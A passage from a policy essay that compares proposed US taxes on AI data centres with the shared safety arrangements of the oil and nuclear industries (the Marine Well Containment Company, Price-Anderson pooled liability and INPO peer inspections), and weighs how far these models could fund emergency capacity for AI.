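Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes the first three, and Jacobs's *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* describes the fourth. The stock tax would create a public fund that pays every American. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) points out that the tax would also apply to companies such as Tesla and Dell.

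Wyden's draft has the best prospects, because he will chair the Senate's tax-writing committee from January 2027. An August white paper from Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) proposed a "low single-digit rate" on the revenue of data centres in the United States. The proposal also covered data centres in space. A tax would apply to American customers' payments to these centres if their owners claimed they were not American, according to Route Fifty's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026).

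A tax with a low rate on revenue can take a large share of profit. A data centre that makes $10 of profit on every $100 of revenue would pay 30% of its profit under a 3% tax, on top of its existing taxes. Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that the combined taxes could exceed 100% of profits in some parts of the country. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that tax experts with different politics have also stressed that the tax code should treat industries alike. The case for an exception is stronger if the tax pays for a cost that the industry creates, such as testing its models.

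So far, safety is not among the stated uses of the money. Wyden's tax would support workers and communities, Warren's would help with household energy costs, and Sanders's fund would mainly make direct payments. The sponsors are responding to voters who are angry about electricity bills and worried about jobs. A tax meant to address those problems does not need to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

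Congress can pass tax laws through a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, which Faivre and Cen count as an advantage over other kinds of AI regulation, though a president can still veto them. In *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), Akin expects Congress to find it easier to remove existing tax breaks than to pass Wyden's new tax. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would end the tax break that lets owners of AI data centres deduct the full cost of equipment immediately. This would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years. If Congress reserved about 3% of that for CAISI, it would cover the $100 million a year in the House draft.

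## Shared emergency equipment in the oil and nuclear industries

A tax on compute would give a government money to buy shared safety capacity. In the oil and nuclear industries, private owners of hazardous facilities pay for such capacity jointly, and the money never passes through a government budget. Oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico share equipment for sealing a blown-out well on the sea floor. Owners of American nuclear reactors share inspectors, emergency equipment and the cost of an accident. Most of these arrangements began only after a disaster, and regulators now require much of what they provide.

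### Why no oil company had a cap ready

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010 while working on BP's Macondo well, killing eleven people. The well lay under 5,000 feet (1,500 metres) of water. Oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico until 15 July, when BP closed the well with a capping stack, a tower of valves that engineers lower onto a wellhead. By then about 4.1 million barrels had escaped.

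BP had to develop much of its equipment during those 86 days. Its exploration plan named only one way to stop a blowout, a relief well, which takes months to drill. The Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama appointed to investigate, found that the industry had spent billions on deepwater drilling technology and "essentially nothing" on dealing with a disaster.

Each company had ordinary financial reasons for this. Suppose ten equal companies can together expect one uncontrolled blowout in 30 years. A system that could cap it quickly costs $1 billion and would save the unlucky company $5 billion. Each company has a one in ten chance of being the unlucky one, so the system is worth only $0.5 billion to it, half the price. All ten together would save $5 billion for $1 billion. (The $1 billion is close to the real price, but the other figures are invented.)

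A capping system is also a best-effort good, because one set of equipment can serve the whole Gulf. A company that waited could hope to borrow another company's. The danger also seemed remote, because companies lost control of wells in the US part of the Gulf 79 times between 1996 and 2009 without causing a major spill.

Much of the harm from an accident would fall on people other than the operator. The Deepwater Horizon spill hurt coastal businesses, and the six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling that followed hurt oil companies that had nothing to do with the well. US law at the time generally capped an operator's liability for economic damage at $75 million, plus the cost of the clean-up. BP eventually paid more than $60 billion, but a company setting its budget in 2009 had little reason to expect a bill of that size. *Deepwater Drilling*, a set of proposals from the economics institute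 Resources for the Future, recommends raising the cap to the damage expected from each well's worst-case spill.

### The Marine Well Containment Company

ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to a shared containment system on 21 July 2010, six days after BP capped the well. The money covered only the initial costs, according to ConocoPhillips' *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico*, and the companies expected to pay more for maintenance and ships. They created the non-profit Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC) that December and had an interim system ready in February 2011.

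MWCC's chief executive told Congress that the interim system could handle 60,000 barrels a day in water up to 8,000 feet deep (Massey (2011), in *Testimony on “Gulf of Mexico”*). MWCC has since added equipment. ExxonMobil's *The energy industry’s joint safety venture, Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC)* lists five capping stacks and two vessels for capturing oil from a well that a capping stack can't fully close.

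MWCC had ten members by the end of March 2011, each with an equal share and an equal vote, according to slides Massey (2011) presented that July. An equal split of the $1 billion comes to $100 million each, a fifth of the system's value to each company in the invented example. Non-members can buy access for individual wells. Guillory (2010) set out the original plan, in which members would share the development and running costs and non-members would pay fees based on their drilling in the Gulf.

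Non-members have to pay because the government won't let them drill without access to such equipment. The offshore regulator, now called the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), introduced this condition in a 2010 notice and later put it into a regulation. An operator must show that it has access to equipment that could close its well or capture the flow if the well were wide open and full of oil. BSEE must approve this before it grants the drilling permit. The regulation also requires a function test of each capping stack every quarter and a pressure test about twice a year, with an independent witness (FindLaw, 2025).

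The rule requires access to the equipment, so a small company doesn't have to own any. It can join MWCC, pay MWCC for access for a single well, or use a competing group, HWCG. Competition between the two groups should limit what either can charge. HWCG's *Well Containment Solution* describes two capping stacks and an agreement that members will send each other experts in an emergency.

MWCC's ten members had drilled about 70% of the Gulf's deepwater wells from 2007 to 2009, so per-well fees matter for the rest. By August 2013 the regulator had approved 119 drilling permits that cited MWCC's system, according to OE Digital's *The evolution and advancement of the capping stack*. AOG Digital's more recent *MWCC Partners with W-Industries On A Multi-Million Dollar Project* reports nine members, which still account for roughly 70% of deepwater drilling.

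The founders acted before the regulator's notice, but regulation still mattered to them because they wanted to drill again. Massey told Congress that companies relying on MWCC had begun to receive permits.

### What the oil companies' system leaves out

A capping stack limits the damage from a blowout but cannot prevent one, and it cannot handle every kind. *Managing Risk through Liability, Regulation, and Innovation*, an early assessment by Anderson, Cohen, Macauley and colleagues, points out that MWCC's planned technology would not have contained the Ixtoc spill of 1979, the Gulf's previous great blowout. It also raises the question of how containment will keep up as companies drill deeper, and recommends outside technical reviews, simulated emergencies and more openness about how MWCC is run.

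Equal shares are simple to agree on, but they don't reward careful drilling, because a member with dangerous wells pays no more than one with safe wells. Resources for the Future suggests risk-based fees, which could help pay for MWCC. Such fees would need a trusted way to rate each well's risk, and members whose wells were rated as high-risk would have a reason to dispute the ratings.

The first system probably cost more than it needed to, which is common when companies buy equipment in a hurry after a disaster. JPT, an oil engineers' magazine, reports that much of the more than $1 billion that MWCC spent went on a specially built pipe to carry oil to the surface. Engineers have since looked for ways to do the job with existing equipment.

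The evidence for strict regulation is stronger than the evidence for shared equipment. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* attributes this to differences in regulation and safety culture. It also criticises the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the industry's safety standards while lobbying against government rules. One industry representative told the Commission that those standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". The Commission wanted the industry to create a separate safety organisation to inspect its members, as nuclear companies had already done.

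### Every reactor owner pays for one accident

American reactor owners have a financial stake in each other's safety. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power and to ensure that accident victims could be compensated. The Act limits what the industry has to pay, but it requires owners to carry insurance and to contribute when another owner's reactor has a serious accident.

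The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, describes the current rules in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of 95 reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. Congressional Research Service (2025) calls this second layer industry self-insurance. If claims look likely to exceed both layers, a court can make the owners pay another 5%, or about $8 million per reactor.

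The insurance, the shared payments and the surcharge add up to $16.3 billion for one accident. Above that amount, Congress has to decide whether to provide disaster relief. The table shows how the cost would be divided.

| Damage from one accident | Bill per reactor | Bill for an owner of ten reactors | Damage left for Congress to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | none | none | none |
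| $5 billion | $47 million | $474 million | none |
| $15 billion | $153 million | $1.5 billion | none |
| $50 billion | $166 million | $1.7 billion | $33.7 billion |

An owner of ten reactors could have to pay almost $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The Act therefore makes the industry pay for much of the harm an accident does to outsiders. In most cases it also makes the operator pay without proof of fault, so victims don't have to show which of several suppliers made the mistake.

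Sharing the bill does less to make an owner careful with its own plant. Once the damage passes $500 million, a company with one reactor pays one ninety-fifth of the shared bill, whether the accident happened at its own plant or another company's. If the accident happened at its own plant, it would also lose its reactor, which is probably the stronger reason to be careful.

Critics see the limit on liability as an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets, while supporters say that the Act guarantees compensation that victims might otherwise get late or not at all (Congressional Research Service, 2018). Both have a point. Two thirds of the damage in the last row of the table has no guaranteed payer, but without the Act, a company with a single plant could go bankrupt long before it had paid $16 billion.

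Owners have never had to make the shared payments. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost insurers about $71 million, well within the $140 million of private cover available at the time. The payment system is therefore untested in practice, and there is no direct proof that the threat of having to pay has made any reactor safer.

### Inspectors from rival companies

The Act gives owners a reason to worry about each other's reactors but no right to inspect them. The industry created a way to do so in 1979, when it responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). All 22 companies licensed to operate or build commercial nuclear plants in the United States belong to it. INPO describes its work in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

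Inspection teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant about every two years. They compare the plant with standards that often go beyond the law and watch its operators handle a simulated emergency. The team scores the plant from 1 to 5 and tells the company's chief executive the result in person. Weak plants get more visits and help. If a company won't respond, INPO can go to its board of directors and, as a last step, suspend its membership.

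A poor result also raises a company's insurance costs. The NRC requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up its own property, and the only insurer that sells it is NEIL, a mutual company owned by the reactor owners. INPO gives its reports to NEIL, and the results affect what members pay. After heavy losses, NEIL can charge its members up to ten times their annual premium, according to Captive International (2019), which gives them another reason to want each other's reactors run safely. A company that INPO suspended could presumably struggle to keep the insurance its licence requires.

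Reputation matters mostly inside the industry, because INPO keeps its reports confidential. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only if outsiders can't use their words against them. That is plausible, but confidentiality also prevents the public from checking whether the inspectors are too lenient with their colleagues.

INPO's budget is about $110 million a year, or $1.2 million per reactor. The risk of shared payments can hardly justify that spending by itself. To break even, INPO would have to lower the yearly chance of a maximum payment by about 0.7 percentage points, and no accident has yet led to a shared payment of any size.

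Reliability is a better reason to pay. At a guessed electricity price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $3.5 million more a year for each extra percentage point of the year it runs. If regulators shut it for six months because of an accident elsewhere, it would lose about $160 million in sales, roughly the most it could have to contribute under the Act. Public reaction can also cost the industry far more than the claims do. The Oil Spill Commission says the reaction to Three Mile Island kept American nuclear power from expanding for more than thirty years.

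INPO reports that reactors have become safer and more reliable since 1979. Unplanned shutdowns have fallen markedly, and the typical reactor is available to produce more than 93% of its potential output. But the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and there is no group of reactors outside INPO to compare with its members, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

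INPO's targeted inspections offer a slightly closer look. After main generator failures doubled between 1999 and 2003, INPO began special visits in 2004 and stopped them once performance improved. By 2016, new generator problems had led it to resume monitoring. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO says its goal of halving serious equipment and operating failures is proving difficult to meet.

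### Emergency stores for any plant

A tsunami knocked out the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, and three reactors melted down. A 1988 rule already required American plants to prepare for a blackout, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the rule assumed a failure that was too short and too mild. On 12 March 2012 it ordered every plant to be able to keep its fuel cool through a much worse event.

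Under the order, a plant responds in three phases, using its installed equipment first, then portable equipment kept at or near the site, and finally supplies from elsewhere. For the last phase, the industry set up two national response centres, each able to serve any American nuclear plant. The NRC has since replaced the order with a permanent regulation.

Equipment that a plant needs within hours has to be close by, so every site buys its own. Plants can sensibly share equipment they need later, because few are likely to need it at once. That assumption could fail if an earthquake or grid failure hit many plants together. The United States has had no such emergency, so the evidence that the shared equipment centres would deliver in time comes from planning and exercises.

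Regulators required each reactor owner and oil company to show that it could get emergency equipment. They did not need to require sharing, because it was the cheapest way to comply.

### What AI shares with wells and reactors

Four conditions helped these industries pay for common safety capacity. The AI industry meets them only in part.

| Condition | Oil | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster everyone could see | Deepwater Horizon | Three Mile Island and Fukushima | none on that scale |
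| A known list of owners | companies that apply to drill in the Gulf | 22 companies | five firms own 71% of compute, but many people can run open models |
| A licence that a regulator can withhold | drilling permit | operating licence | no US licence to train or release a model |
| Equipment that is cheap beside the loss | about $1 billion, against more than $60 billion for BP | $110 million a year for INPO, against up to $16.3 billion in shared damages | probably, but nobody knows what equipment would work |

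Of the conditions that led oil and nuclear companies to share emergency equipment, a disaster may be the hardest to replace in AI. BP's well leaked in one place for almost three months, and everybody knew it was BP's. Harm from AI can be diffuse and hard to trace, so even a serious accident might not persuade other companies that they could be next. Waiting for a clear-cut accident would also be reckless if the first one could do irreversible harm.

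Governments could create the licence now. A rule modelled on the drilling regulation would require developers to show that they have access to an emergency response team before training or releasing a very capable model. Data centres already need building permits and grid connections, but a condition on those would apply to the owner of the chips instead of the developer. The AI companies' planned standards body would have neither a licence nor a mutual insurer like NEIL to back it.

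Spare chips for such a team would be cheap. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $219 million, or 0.03% of what the five largest cloud operators spend annually on property and equipment at their recent rate. But a capping stack works because all the oil comes out of one pipe. If thieves copied a model onto thousands of computers, the team would have no single point at which to stop it, and might achieve more by repairing the software under attack.

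Sharing the cost of accidents might suit AI better than sharing equipment. Suppose the five labs whose compute use Epoch AI has estimated had to cover $15 billion of damage in proportion to that use. OpenAI would owe about $4.3 billion and SpaceXAI, the smallest, about $1.5 billion, whichever lab had caused the harm. Each lab would have a much larger stake in the others' safety than the owner of one of 95 reactors has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes an insurance mandate designed to encourage AI developers to form a specialised or mutual insurer for catastrophes. Under either scheme, the law would have to specify who pays when a customer misuses a model or a third party modifies an open one. Price-Anderson avoids most such disputes by assigning the cost to the reactor's operator.

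Competition also makes sharing harder for AI labs than for utilities. A utility gains nothing by starting its reactor a month before another utility does, and telling others about a faulty pump doesn't help them overtake it. AI labs are racing each other, and some of their safety findings would help a rival, though shared emergency equipment mostly would not.

Blomquist and colleagues expect AI safety to move from national to international standards, and nuclear operators have already made much of that move. INPO runs the Atlanta centre of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members include every American nuclear utility and two Chinese companies, and engineers from different countries take part in its inspections. In recent years, however, increasingly complex American export controls have reduced how much INPO can share abroad. AI companies would face the same difficulty from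 the start, because the United States already restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China.
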